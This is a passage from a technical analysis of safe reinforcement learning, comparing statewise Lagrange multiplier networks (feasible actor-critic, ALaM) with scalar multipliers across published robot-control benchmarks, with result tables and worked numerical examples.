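A cost value of zero at the start means that no later step incurs any cost, and Zhang and colleagues build their formulation on this property. If the start is over the limit, some later state incurs a cost, and that state and every state on the way to it are over their own limits too. The multipliers of all these states rise, including the one for the state where the agent makes the harmful choice.

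The example shows this if we set the limit to zero and remove the unavoidable cost of 3, which would otherwise make the start infeasible. The cost value is then y in both states. While y is positive, λ(s₁) rises and y = 5 − λ(s₁)/2 falls, so λ(s₁) approaches 10 and y approaches 0, the correct answer. The start's multiplier also levels off. A zero limit can still make multipliers diverge for a separate reason, given in the section on theory.

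The SafeRL-Kit paper comes close to this case. Zhang and colleagues require Q_C(s,a) ≤ 0.1 at every visited state in all their tasks. With γ = 0.99, a certain violation within the next 229 steps would break that limit. They also define the optimal safe policy state by state, as the action that maximises Q(s,a) among those with Q_C(s,a) within the limit. With a larger limit, this definition can conflict with the constraint at every visited state. In the two-step example with a limit of 6, the constraint requires y ≤ 3, but considering s₁ alone, the best permitted action is y = 5. No policy satisfies the state-by-state definition in both states, because y = 5 leaves no permitted action at the start, and any other y is not the best permitted action in s₁. At a limit of 0.1 the conflict is slight, because a feasible state can have at most a 10% chance of an unavoidable violation at its own step,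 and one such step can push the cost value over the limit by less than 0.1.

GUARD also sets its target cost to zero for every safe method. So among these experiments, the mismatch between the start state's multiplier and the current state's could be largest in the obstacle tasks of Ma and colleagues, which have a limit of 10.

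## What did the original experiments show?

In 2021, Ma and colleagues tested feasible actor-critic on those obstacle tasks and on three simulated robots that had to walk under a speed limit. They chose the speed-limit tasks because these seemed simple enough for the assumptions of their reward theorem to hold, and they expected higher return there. They wanted to show on the obstacle tasks that every episode stays within its limit.

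The experiments ran each method five times with different random seeds and took three baselines from code that OpenAI had published. All three are on-policy and limit only the average cost. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian each use a scalar multiplier and differ in their base algorithm. TRPO restricts how far one update can move the policy, and PPO gets a similar effect with less computation by removing the incentive for large changes. CPO, from *Constrained Policy Optimization*, carries no multiplier over from one update to the next. At each update, it looks for the best small change to the policy that keeps the estimated average cost within the limit.

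### Walking under a speed limit

HalfCheetah and Walker2d are two-legged robots that move in a vertical plane, and Ant has four legs. All three had a speed limit of 1.5. Each entry below gives the mean and one standard deviation across the five runs.

| Robot | Measure | Feasible actor-critic | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Return | 1318 ± 26 | 1303 ± 120 | 967 ± 56 | 1180 ± 432 |
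| | Speed | 1.46 ± 0.01 | 1.41 ± 0.01 | 1.43 ± 0.13 | 1.63 ± 0.07 |
| Walker2d | Return | 1651 ± 314 | 979 ± 400 | 1483 ± 384 | 460 ± 69 |
| | Speed | 1.43 ± 0.21 | 1.32 ± 0.05 | 1.67 ± 0.20 | 1.50 ± 0.09 |
| Ant | Return | 2121 ± 68 | 1898 ± 111 | 2017 ± 119 | 1646 ± 117 |
| | Speed | 1.48 ± 0.05 | 1.44 ± 0.05 | 1.52 ± 0.15 | 1.43 ± 0.03 |

Feasible actor-critic had the highest average return on every robot, with an average speed under the limit. Its lead over the best baseline was 1% on HalfCheetah, 11% on Walker2d and 5% on Ant. With five runs and spreads this wide, none of those leads is clearly larger than the variation between seeds. Ant comes closest, with a lead of 104 and a standard error of about 61. Feasible actor-critic compares better if methods that broke the limit are excluded. On Walker2d, TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 1483 but broke the limit with an average speed of 1.67,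 and the best return among baselines that stayed within the limit was 979. Feasible actor-critic did not stay within the limit in every run either. Ma and colleagues say that it found a policy within the limit on Walker2d "with most random seeds".

These tasks give no evidence about individual states because the table lists only average speeds. A robot that alternates between speeds of 1 and 2 has the same average as one that always moves at 1.5.

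### Buttons and goals among obstacles

The other two tasks come from OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated environments in which a robot has to cross a cluttered area to complete a task. In Point-Button, a simple robot called Point has to reach the right button while avoiding fixed obstacles and moving blocks. In Car-Goal, a wheeled robot has to get past obstacles to reach a destination. In both tasks, at most 10% of steps may be unsafe, which is the rule behind the limit of 10.

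After training, Ma and colleagues ran 100 test episodes for each method and called an episode dangerous if more than 10% of its steps were unsafe. The table follows an earlier version of their paper and marks two Car-Goal entries that the third version changed.

| Task | Measure | Feasible actor-critic | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | Return | 17.08 ± 3.55 | 25.67 ± 1.96 | 18.76 ± 1.42 | 20.48 ± 0.63 |
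| | Unsafe steps (%) | 9.29 ± 0.76 | 13.19 ± 0.69 | 10.47 ± 5.36 | 11.08 ± 0.86 |
| | Dangerous episodes in 100 | 3 | 73 | 52 | 66 |
| Car-Goal | Return | 3.80 ± 2.32, later 7.51 | 18.62 ± 3.25 | 12.49 ± 1.31 | 5.01 ± 1.46 |
| | Unsafe steps (%) | 8.79 ± 3.77 | 16.71 ± 1.87 | 12.29 ± 1.64 | 7.05 ± 2.10 |
| | Dangerous episodes in 100 | 8 | 77 | 69 | 2, later 47 |

The most informative comparison is between feasible actor-critic and TRPO-Lagrangian in Point-Button. Their average rates of unsafe steps were close, at 9.29% and 10.47%, but feasible actor-critic had 3 dangerous episodes and TRPO-Lagrangian had 52. If the test episodes had about the same average rate as the training data, nearly all episodes under feasible actor-critic must have had rates a little below the 10% limit. A limit on each starting state should have this effect when it binds almost everywhere.

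The other counts are harder to interpret, because most baselines also violated the constraint they were trained to meet. In Point-Button, every baseline had an average rate above 10%, as did CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian in Car-Goal. Many of their episodes would have been dangerous even if the harm had been spread evenly across them. Ma and colleagues conclude that about half the episodes can violate the limit even when the average meets it. In the earlier version, the only baseline whose average met the limit was PPO-Lagrangian in Car-Goal, which had 2 dangerous episodes, fewer than feasible actor-critic.

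They attributed that result to luck, because the cost of PPO-Lagrangian oscillated around the limit throughout training and training happened to stop at a low point. The third version reports 47 dangerous episodes for the same method and task, which supports the explanation. But for any method that oscillates, a count taken at the end of training depends on when training stops, and Zhang and colleagues also found noticeable oscillations in the training results of feasible actor-critic. Ma and colleagues give one count per method, with no spread across the five runs.

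In Car-Goal, the average rate for feasible actor-critic was 8.79% across five runs, but at least one run must have averaged above the 10% limit. The earlier version reports a standard deviation of 3.77, and if every run had averaged 10% or less, the standard deviation could have been at most about 2.7.

### The price in return

Feasible actor-critic's safer episodes earned less reward. In Point-Button, it earned 9% less than TRPO-Lagrangian and 33% less than CPO. In Car-Goal, it earned 7.51, which is 40% less than TRPO-Lagrangian's 12.49. In the earlier version, the gap was 70%.

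That version acknowledges that these results contradict the reward theorem and attributes this to the complexity of the tasks, which break the theorem's assumptions. That explanation is unnecessary, because the theorem has its inequality backwards and a statewise limit should reduce reward even when all the assumptions hold. The baselines also took more unsafe steps than the rule allows, and some of their return probably came from those steps, which would explain part of the gap.

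A baseline with a stricter average limit would have been more useful. TRPO-Lagrangian with a limit such as 8% or 7% would have had fewer dangerous episodes and a lower return. If Ma and colleagues had lowered the limit until TRPO-Lagrangian also had about 3 dangerous episodes in Point-Button, the difference in return would have measured what a separate multiplier for each state adds. Because every method aimed at 10%, counting dangerous episodes favours the method that tries to keep each episode under the limit over methods that try only to bring the average to it.

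### Cost values across states

The most direct evidence about individual states is a histogram from Point-Button. At several points in training, Ma and colleagues used the learned critic to estimate the cost value of each state in a training batch. Most states had estimated values below the limit of 10 under feasible actor-critic, most were above it under CPO, and roughly half were above it under TRPO-Lagrangian. The earlier version describes the same pattern for PPO-Lagrangian, with the peak of the distribution exactly on the limit.

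Ma and colleagues take this peak to be the average that the constraint controls, but the peak and the average can differ. In the earlier example with ten starting states, the average was exactly at the limit and only one start was over it, so the average constraint does not imply that half the states will be unsafe. Half were unsafe in this task because cost values happened to spread fairly evenly around the limit. The states in a batch also come from all stages of an episode, whereas the average constraint concerns only the first state.

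The critics are the weak point of this evidence. Feasible actor-critic trains its multipliers on the critic's estimate, and dual ascent stops raising a multiplier when that estimate reaches the limit. If the critic's estimates were all 20% too low, the histogram would look just as good, but states that appeared to be at 10 would have a true cost value of 12.5. An error in this direction is likely, since training steers the policy toward actions whose cost the single cost critic underestimates. Zhang and colleagues later trained two cost critics and used the higher estimate to avoid this. The baselines' cost critics learn from different data and can have different errors, so the histogram compares estimates that may not be equally accurate.

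The test episodes are a partial check on the critic's cost estimates, because their costs came from the simulator. In Point-Button, about half the episodes were dangerous under TRPO-Lagrangian and 3% under feasible actor-critic, which matches the histogram. An average rate of 9.29% is also roughly consistent with cost values a little under 10. Feasible actor-critic's critic was therefore probably fairly accurate on average, though it could have been wrong in rare, dangerous states that contribute little to an average.

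Ma and colleagues also showed the multipliers at three moments from each of two randomly chosen test episodes. In the Point-Button episode, the robot waited for the moving blocks to pass and then went around the fixed obstacles to the button. In the Car-Goal episode, it first moved to a side of the area with few obstacles and then drove straight to the destination. The multiplier, which sets the weight on cost, was high when obstacles blocked the robot's way and zero when the way was clear. Two episodes are too few to show how often the multiplier was wrong, and nobody had an independent map of the feasible states in these tasks to compare it with. The Point-Button robot waited for the blocks and then finished its task safely, so its state was evidently feasible while it waited. This fits the earlier point that a large multiplier need not mean that a state is infeasible.

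### What counts as a dangerous episode

Feasible actor-critic constrains the expected discounted cost from a state, whereas the count of dangerous episodes is based on the undiscounted share of unsafe steps in one complete episode.

The agent from the earlier example that was unsafe for only its first 11 steps would pass this count, even though its starting state violates the constraint.

Errors in the other direction are possible too. A state with a cost value of 9 is within its limit, but some episodes from it will go worse than expected and end up above 10%. So a policy can satisfy every statewise constraint and still have a few dangerous episodes. The 3 dangerous episodes in Point-Button could be due to this kind of bad luck, starts from which no policy is safe, or failures of training.

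The count also doesn't reflect severity. An episode with 101 unsafe steps out of 1,000 counts as dangerous, as does one with 900, but one with 99 doesn't. This makes the count sensitive to small shifts when a method's average rate is close to 10%, as it was for TRPO-Lagrangian in Point-Button. A direct test would be to run many episodes from the same starting state, average their discounted costs, and repeat this for many starting states. Ma and colleagues had already done a simple version of this in the braking task by mapping the starting states from which a policy with a scalar multiplier avoided a collision.

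### Old data and fresh data

Besides its multiplier network, feasible actor-critic differs from the baselines in using SAC, which lets it reuse old data. Every baseline discards its data after an update. Any advantage in return or stability could therefore come from SAC, the replay buffer, the multiplier network, or a combination of them.

The speed-limit results indicate how much the base algorithm alone can matter. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian both use a scalar multiplier, but the higher of their returns is 22% above the lower on HalfCheetah and Ant, and more than three times the lower on Walker2d. These gaps are all larger than feasible actor-critic's lead over the best baseline.

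The baselines may also have performed worse because each update used too little data. Ma and colleagues list a batch size of 2,048 for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, and episodes last up to 1,000 steps. If each update uses only that much new data, it covers about two complete episodes. A scalar multiplier based on the average cost of two episodes will change with chance differences between them, which could explain some of the oscillation that Ma and colleagues attribute to the method itself.

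They also adjusted feasible actor-critic for each group of tasks, using different update intervals and reward scales, but they list only one set of values for each baseline. Their learning curves plot results against the number of updates, which makes the methods hard to compare because one draws 256 stored transitions per update and another collects new ones. Isolating the effect of the multiplier would require a comparison with SAC using a scalar multiplier, the same replay buffer and the same cost critic. None of the three baselines comes close to that.

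## Does the gain remain when both methods share the same learning algorithm?

Zhang and colleagues came close to that comparison in SafeRL-Kit, which runs a scalar multiplier and a multiplier network on TD3, an off-policy algorithm similar to SAC. The network usually led to fewer unsafe steps, but the difference was often smaller than the spread between runs. Two sets of tests on TRPO, an on-policy algorithm, gave opposite results.

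### Six tasks on TD3

Both methods in SafeRL-Kit use the policy loss of feasible actor-critic without its entropy term. They differ only in that one learns a single multiplier λ and the other learns a multiplier λ(s) for each state. Both use a cost limit of 0.1.

In SpeedLimit, a four-legged robot must stay under 1.5 m/s. In Stabilization, a cart must balance a pole without letting it swing too fast. In PathTracking, a quadrotor must follow a circle without leaving a permitted area, and in SafetyGym, a simple robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In PandaPush, a robot arm must push one cube past another, and in SafeDriving, a car must avoid other vehicles and stay on the road. Each entry gives the mean of five training runs and its 95% confidence interval, with the scalar multiplier first and the network second.

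| Task | Unsafe steps in tests (%) | Return in tests | Unsafe steps during training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | 27.17 ± 14.00 / 1.07 ± 0.58 | 897 ± 78 / 979 ± 12 | 8.01 ± 3.28 / 1.85 ± 0.40 |
| Stabilization | 0.03 ± 0.06 / 0.02 ± 0.03 | 232 ± 2 / 214 ± 19 | 9.05 ± 0.85 / 2.07 ± 0.19 |
| PathTracking | 5.77 ± 2.27 / 6.33 ± 3.55 | 241 ± 2 / 218 ± 29 | 12.18 ± 2.10 / 11.92 ± 2.43 |
| SafetyGym | 2.47 ± 0.41 / 1.84 ± 0.88 | 12.28 ± 0.87 / 9.66 ± 1.24 | 4.31 ± 0.27 / 3.97 ± 0.42 |
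| PandaPush | 6.28 ± 4.44 / 3.48 ± 2.55 | 0.77 ± 0.35 / 0.92 ± 0.08 | 10.37 ± 2.52 / 4.28 ± 2.84 |
| SafeDriving | 1.85 ± 0.98 / 0.66 ± 0.10 | 0.74 ± 0.05 / 0.69 ± 0.04 | 2.33 ± 0.44 / 1.30 ± 0.13 |

In testing, the network had a lower average rate of unsafe steps on every task except PathTracking, but the two methods' intervals for this rate overlap on four tasks and are separate only on SpeedLimit and SafeDriving. The network also had a lower return on four tasks, but the return intervals are separate only on SafetyGym, where the network's return was 21% lower.

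The network's advantage is clearer during training. The agent with the network had fewer unsafe steps on all six tasks, and the intervals overlap only on PathTracking and SafetyGym. On Stabilization, both agents ended up almost perfectly safe, but the agent with the scalar was unsafe on 9% of its training steps, compared with 2% for the agent with the network. This difference would matter for a robot that learns outside a simulator.

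Two rows may contain errors. The scalar's test rate on PandaPush, 6.28 ± 4.44, is identical to the entry for a different method in the same table, so one of the two may be a copying error. On PathTracking, an ablation table elsewhere in the paper lists the unconstrained policy's rate of unsafe steps as 24.20%, exactly half the 48.40% in this row, so the row's scale is in doubt.

Both methods violated their own constraints on most tasks. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.1 allows about 0.1% unsafe steps, by the same conversion that turned a 10% rule into a limit of 10. Both methods got below that rate only on Stabilization.

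### How fast the multiplier should learn

Zhang and colleagues also varied the multiplier's learning rate and found that both methods were sensitive to it. The multiplier's oscillations disturbed the learning curves, and a higher rate could sharply reduce performance. The effect was worse for the network. They give no numbers for this result, but they advise keeping the multiplier's learning rate far below the policy's.

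Part of the reason may be that the same learning rate η changes a network's output more than it changes a single multiplier. A dual step changes a single multiplier by η times the excess. When a network trains on one state s, plain gradient ascent changes λ(s) by that amount times the sum of the squared entries of ∇λ(s), the gradient with respect to the weights. For the two-weight network λ(s) = w₀ + w₁s, that sum is 1 + s², so at s = 2 the network's step is five times as large as the single multiplier's.

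A larger step can make a stable learning rate unstable. In the example with two starting states, the cost value in B is 12 − 4.5λ(B) and the limit is 6. Dual ascent on a single number converges to the correct value, 4/3, only if η is below 2/4.5 ≈ 0.44. Above that, each update overshoots by more than the previous error. If the two-weight network outputs λ(B), with B at s = 2 and no other states in the batch, η must be below 0.09.

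Adam rescales the gradients, so this arithmetic does not apply exactly. But each weight still moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, and thousands of small changes in the same direction can add up to a large change in the multiplier.

### Forty-five tasks on TRPO

In GUARD, Zhao and colleagues compared TRPO-FAC with TRPO-Lagrangian, which uses one multiplier for all states. They tested nine robots, from a simple point to a humanoid, on four kinds of task: reaching a goal, pushing a ball, chasing moving targets and defending an area. Each robot faced either eight hazards, which are fixed danger zones, or eight ghosts, which move towards it. The cost limit was always zero. Each score is the average of two training runs and is reported without a measure of spread.

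The scores are the return and total cost per episode at the end of training, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. Results were mixed on three of the tasks that involve reaching goals among ghosts. The scalar multiplier's score comes first in each entry.

| Robot | Return | Episode cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 26.33 / 25.95 | 2.15 / 2.57 | 0.0034 / 0.0036 |
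| Walker (two legs) | 33.25 / 45.01 | 2.51 / 4.94 | 0.0054 / 0.0071 |
| Arm3 (three-joint arm) | 15.49 / 37.98 | 7.51 / 6.97 | 0.0058 / 0.0073 |

The scalar multiplier was slightly better on all three measures with Point. With Walker, the network had 35% more return but almost twice the cost. With Arm3, the network had more than twice the scalar's return and 7% less cost per episode at the end of training, although it incurred more cost over training as a whole.

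The next table counts the tasks on which the network did better than the scalar.

| Group of nine tasks | Higher return | Lower episode cost | Lower cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, with hazards | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Goal, with ghosts | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Push, with hazards | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chase, with hazards | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Defense, with hazards | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| All 45 tasks | 36 | 13 | 9 |

The multiplier network had both a higher return and a higher episode cost than the scalar multiplier on 26 of the 45 tasks. The network had a higher return and a lower cost on 10 tasks, and the scalar did on 6. On the other 3, the network had a lower return and a lower cost. The network's episode cost was a median of 29% higher than the scalar's. It had a lower cost rate on nine tasks, but five of those used the drone, which incurred little cost under any method.

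Zhao and colleagues similarly conclude that the network gives stable and favourable reward but tends to raise cost, most visibly with the swimmer and the ant. When these robots had to reach goals among hazards, episode cost was 80% higher with the network than with the scalar for the swimmer, and about twice as high for the ant.

A weaker penalty would also produce this pattern. Lowering a scalar multiplier normally raises both return and cost, so the network may have put less weight on cost than the scalar did. To separate the two explanations, Zhao and colleagues would have needed to run each method at several penalty strengths and compare returns at equal cost. If TRPO-FAC also follows GUARD's printed objective, which reduces to a single multiplier, the comparison is between two ways of training a scalar multiplier.

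A lower cost did not always mean success. When the Point robot had to defend an area, unconstrained TRPO had a return of 72 and an episode cost of 37.5. The scalar multiplier cut the cost to 1.18 with a return of −12. The multiplier network cut it to 0.73, but its return of −269 means the agent had largely stopped doing the task.

### Fourteen tasks with the opposite result

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, used the same two methods as baselines for their own algorithm, SCPO. They again built everything on TRPO, with a cost limit of zero and two training runs per task. Their learning rates for the two multipliers match those in GUARD. In the tasks, a robot has to reach a goal past one, four or eight obstacles, which are either hazards or solid pillars.

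Here the network had a lower episode cost on 12 of the 14 tasks, and the median reduction across all 14 was 41%. Its cost rate was lower on 13 tasks and tied on the other. Its return was higher on six tasks, but the two methods' returns differed by less than 3% on every task. The table gives the episode cost on the six tasks with eight obstacles.

| Robot and obstacles | Unconstrained TRPO | Scalar multiplier | Multiplier network | SCPO |
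|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, hazards | 0.541 | 0.512 | 0.482 | 0.143 |
| Point, pillars | 3.481 | 0.663 | 0.426 | 0.259 |
| Swimmer, hazards | 0.484 | 0.421 | 0.561 | 0.153 |
| Drone, floating hazards | 0.456 | 0.196 | 0.107 | 0.048 |
| Ant, hazards | 0.187 | 0.167 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Walker, hazards | 0.327 | 0.219 | 0.128 | 0.055 |

Zhao and colleagues write in the SCPO paper that feasible actor-critic rests on strong assumptions and "performs poorly in practice". This is fair in comparison with SCPO, which had a lower episode cost on all 14 tasks, but not in comparison with a scalar multiplier, at least on these tasks.

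*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) reruns the two baselines with a point robot among one, four and eight pillars. The network's episode cost was 14%, 41% and 43% lower than the scalar's, respectively. Such scores can vary widely between papers, however. SCPO's episode cost among eight pillars was 3.26 in these tests, compared with 0.26 in its own paper, although the set-ups may not be identical.

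### Why the two sets of TRPO results may disagree

Chance is unlikely to explain these splits. If the two multipliers were equally good and the tasks independent, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 or 32 to 13 would each occur about one time in a hundred.

One difference is episode length. In GUARD's goal tasks, a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches one, and an episode can last 1,000 steps. In the SCPO tasks, the episode ends at the goal, so the episode costs of agents with a scalar multiplier are typically about ten times smaller than in GUARD's.

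This affects the two multipliers differently. With a limit of zero, the measured excess is the cost itself, which is never negative, so a scalar multiplier can never fall. Its final size depends on its learning rate, the number of updates and the size of the costs during training. Suppose it is updated once per round for 200 rounds at the published rate of 0.005. An average cost of 4 would raise it by 4 in total, and an average cost of 0.5 would raise it by 0.5. Adam trains the multiplier network and largely cancels the scale of the costs, so the network's multipliers should grow at a similar pace in both sets of tasks.

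The scores fit this explanation, since the scalar multiplier's results changed more between the two settings than the multiplier network's did. Relative to unconstrained TRPO, the scalar reduced episode cost by a median of 70% in GUARD but only 28% in the SCPO tasks, while the network's median reductions were 65% and 55%.

An experiment in the SCPO paper also shows that the scalar had room to improve. When Zhao and colleagues scaled up its penalty for the point robot among eight hazards, the episode cost and cost rate both fell significantly, but the return rose much more slowly during training. They did not scale the network's penalty in the same way, so we don't know which of the two is better at equal cost. If the scale of the costs explains the gain, the network's practical benefit is that it needs less retuning from task to task. Updating the scalar with Adam might give the same benefit.

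### Average cost and safety in each state

Every score in these comparisons is an average over episodes or steps, so it cannot show harm concentrated in a few episodes, which feasible actor-critic is meant to prevent. For the hazards in the SCPO tasks, the cost at each step is the depth of the robot's intrusion, so a brief deep intrusion and a long shallow one can have the same total cost.

With a limit of zero, the average and statewise constraints allow the same policies, because costs are never negative and the average cost value can be zero only if it is zero from every starting state. Any difference between the methods then has to come from training. SafeRL-Kit's limit of 0.1 is close to this case, since at most 1% of starting states can have a cost value of 10 or more. The two constraints differ much more at a limit such as 10, which Ma and colleagues used in their obstacle tasks, but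 none of these comparisons uses a limit that high.

At a low limit, the rate of unsafe steps gives some information about individual states, but it understates how many exceed the limit. Suppose an agent is certain to be unsafe at step 500 of a 1,000-step episode and is safe at every other step. Its rate of unsafe steps is 0.1%, but the unsafe state and the 229 states before it, 23% of the episode, all have a cost value above SafeRL-Kit's limit of 0.1.

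The dangerous-episode counts and cost-value histogram of Ma and colleagues come closer to measuring safety in each state, but without a shared base algorithm.

The cost rate that the SCPO paper calls "state-wise cost" is the average cost per step over all of training. The paper also has a stricter measure, the largest cost in each episode, which SCPO was designed to limit. The algorithm tracks the episode's largest cost so far as part of the state and counts only the increases. These increases sum to the episode's largest cost, so TRPO's method for handling sums can constrain it. The constraint is still on the expected value, averaged over starts, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that violations remain possible in deployment. They plot the largest cost per episode only for SCPO, on the ant and walker tasks with eight hazards, and not for the scalar multiplier or the multiplier network.

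## How have later algorithms changed the multiplier update?

Ma and colleagues trained their multiplier network by gradient ascent on its weights and reported that training still oscillated. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, a 2025 robot-learning paper, still applies gradient updates to a statewise multiplier network, which keeps a robot's policy close to a human operator's corrections. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a replacement for the gradient rule, the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM), which changes both the penalty in the policy's loss and how the multiplier network learns. Other researchers replace the multiplier network with a fixed penalty or with separate rules for safe and unsafe states.

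### How one state's update moves the others

Write F(s) = v_C(s) − d for the excess of a state's cost value over the limit. A gradient ascent step on one state s adds ηF(s)∇λ(s) to the network's weights, where η is the step size. If the step is small, the multiplier of another state s′ changes by about

ηF(s) × (∇λ(s) · ∇λ(s′))

The last factor is the dot product of two gradients. In a table with one entry per state, this product is zero for any two different states, so updating one multiplier doesn't change the others. In a network, it is usually positive for similar states.

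For the two-weight network λ(s) = w₀ + w₁s, the dot product of the multiplier's gradients at s and s′ is 1 + ss′. A violation at s = 2 therefore raises the multiplier by 5ηF at s = 2, 3ηF at s = 1 and ηF at s = 0, even if the other two states are safe. A state exactly at its limit has F = 0, so it adds nothing to the update, but updates from other states can still change its multiplier.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this aggravates an existing fault in dual ascent, which reacts late and overshoots. A network spreads each overshoot to safe states near the hazard, where the policy becomes too cautious. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026) cites work from 2020 where a multiplier network that is too small enforces averages of the constraints instead of each one. In the extreme case, a network with a single constant weight is just a scalar multiplier.

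### A penalty that responds at once

ALaM starts from the constraint F(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state. It turns this into an equation by adding a slack variable p(s) ≥ 0, which is the room left under the limit, so that F(s) + p(s) = 0. The augmented Lagrangian penalises any departure from this equation in proportion to its size and again in proportion to its square:

minimise −J(π) + E_s[ λ(s)(F(s) + p(s)) + (ρ/2)(F(s) + p(s))² ]

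The penalty factor ρ sets the strength of the squared term. No network has to learn p, because the expression is a parabola in p for each state. Its lowest point is at p = −λ/ρ − F, so the best non-negative choice is that number or zero, whichever is larger. Call the resulting sum m:

m(s) = F(s) + p(s) = max(F(s), −λ(s)/ρ)

The penalty for a state is then λm + (ρ/2)m², and the slack has disappeared. The slope of this penalty with respect to F is

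max(λ(s) + ρF(s), 0)

which is the weight that the policy update puts on cost in that state. In feasible actor-critic, the weight is λ(s) alone.

With λ = 1 and ρ = 2, the weight is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 if F = 0.3. If F = −0.8, the sum is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which the floor raises to 0. Feasible actor-critic would use a weight of 1 in both cases until the next update to its multiplier network. The difference matters most in a state whose multiplier is still zero. Cost has no effect on the policy there in feasible actor-critic, whereas with ρ = 2 an excess of 0.3 immediately gets a weight of 0.6.

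State B from the first section shows how the squared penalty affects stability. At speed x, its reward value is 8x − x² and its cost value is 3x. The cost limit is 6, so the correct multiplier is 4/3. Suppose the policy finds its best speed after each multiplier update. Plain dual ascent with a step size of 2 takes the multiplier from 0 to 12, where the agent stands still, and the next step returns it to 0. With the squared penalty and ρ = 2, the best speed at λ = 0 is 2.2 and the excess cost is 0.6, so the multiplier moves to 1.2, then to 1.32 and 1.332. Each update multiplies the remaining error by 2/(2 + 9ρ), which lies between 0 and 1 for every positive ρ, so the multiplier never overshoots.

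A quadratic penalty without a multiplier would leave B over its limit. At λ = 0, the cost value is 6.6 with ρ = 2 and still 6.26 with ρ = 5. Wiedemann and colleagues explain that a quadratic penalty generally gives the exact constrained solution only as its weight goes to infinity. The multiplier removes the remaining excess at a finite ρ.

Their experiments, on a task outside reinforcement learning, give some independent support for combining the two. They trained a small network to fit an increasing curve to noisy data, then checked the curve for any decreasing stretch. There was none in 2 of 100 runs with an ordinary Lagrangian, 73 of 100 with the augmented Lagrangian, and every run with their own method. Their method keeps the slack variable and learns it with a second network, because a penalty on violations alone stops correcting a network once the constraint holds, and later training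 steps can bring the violation back.

### From gradient ascent to regression

The same weight gives ALaM its new multiplier. At the optimum of the original problem, λ(s) times the cost gradient balances the reward gradient. After the policy has minimised the augmented loss, max(λ(s) + ρF(s), 0) times the cost gradient balances it instead. Zhang and colleagues therefore use this number as the next multiplier. They call it the dual target and train the network to match it by regression, with the loss

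L_λ = E_s[ (λ(s) − target(s))² ],  target(s) = max(λ(s) + ρF(s), 0)

The program treats the target as a constant when it computes the gradient. For λ = 1 and ρ = 2, the targets are the weights found above, 1.6 for F = 0.3 and 0 for F = −0.8.

They present regression as a departure from gradient ascent, but the first step is the same wherever the floor at zero does not apply. The gradient for one state is 2(λ − target)∇λ. Since the target is λ + ρF, this equals −2ρF∇λ, and a descent step with learning rate β adds

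2βρF(s)∇λ(s)

to the weights. This is the gradient ascent step ηF(s)∇λ(s) with η = 2βρ. The spread to other states is the same as well.

The two methods start to differ at the second gradient step if the target is fixed. In the example with three states and the two-weight network, the cost values are 4, 6 and 8.4, the limit is 6, and each state's multiplier starts at 0.8. With ρ = 0.2, the initial targets are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.28. The table shows the multipliers after five gradient steps of size 0.2 on half the summed squared error, first with targets recomputed from the network's latest output before every step and then with fixed targets. The last column shows the best fit the network can reach.

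| Cost value | Target | Five steps, recomputed targets | Five steps, fixed targets | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.84 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 8.4 | 1.28 | 2.8 | 1.19 | 1.27 |

When the targets are recomputed, every step repeats the same update, and the result is the same as with gradient ascent earlier. If the targets are fixed instead, the target for the state at its limit equals its old multiplier. The first step raises that multiplier to 1.01, and the later steps move it back toward the target.

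The floor at zero makes a second difference, and this one is present from the first step. In the earlier example of a hazard at s = 2 that the policy has learned to avoid, each gradient ascent step on the safe state s = 0, where F = −2, lowers the hazard's multiplier too. Suppose the multiplier at s = 0 is already zero. Under regression with ρ = 0.2, the target there is max(0 − 0.4, 0) = 0, which the network already returns, so the hazard keeps its multiplier. (Softplus would weaken the unwanted push in gradient ascent but not remove it.)

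### Does the algorithm hold the target fixed?

In the theory, the update computes new multipliers from the old ones, which stay fixed while the network is trained to match the new ones. The printed algorithm is less clear on this point. It computes the target in the loss from the network's current weights, then takes five gradient steps on that loss. The pseudocode lists frozen copies of all four critics, but it stores neither the targets nor a copy of the old multiplier network. A program that followed it literally would recompute the target at every step, as in the third column of the table. Apart from the floor at zero, this is gradient ascent with five steps.

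An implementation could fix this by computing the targets once per cycle if it uses a single batch, or by keeping a copy of the old network if each step draws a new batch. Zhang and colleagues may well do one of these, since they describe the update as explicitly fitting the theoretical target.

Fixing the target may make little difference at these settings. The multiplier's learning rate is 10⁻⁵, so five steps probably move it only a small part of the way to the target. The error would then barely change between steps, and fixed and recomputed targets would give nearly the same result.

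### SAC-ALaM and its penalty schedule

SAC-ALaM builds this update into soft actor-critic. The policy minimises

E_s E_a[ α log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s,a), Q₂(s,a)) ] + E_s[ λ(s)m(s) + (ρ/2)m(s)² ]

with states drawn from the replay buffer. The first part is the usual SAC loss. For the second, the algorithm draws five actions from the policy, takes the higher of two cost critics' estimates for each, and averages them. Feasible actor-critic needed only one action because its penalty was linear in the estimate. A squared penalty is different, since the average of a square is larger than the square of an average. If the estimates for single actions have a mean excess of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected square is 0.25 with one action and 0.05 with five independent ones.

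The theory uses a limit of zero, but the experiments relax it to 0.1 to keep the policy from becoming too cautious. This presumably means that F is the cost value minus 0.1. F can then be no lower than −0.1, so the case F = −0.8 would need a larger limit or a different measure of safety. This lower bound also makes the update lopsided, since with ρ at its maximum of 5, a target can be at most 0.5 below the current multiplier but almost 500 above it.

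The factor ρ starts low and grows. After each multiplier update, the algorithm computes

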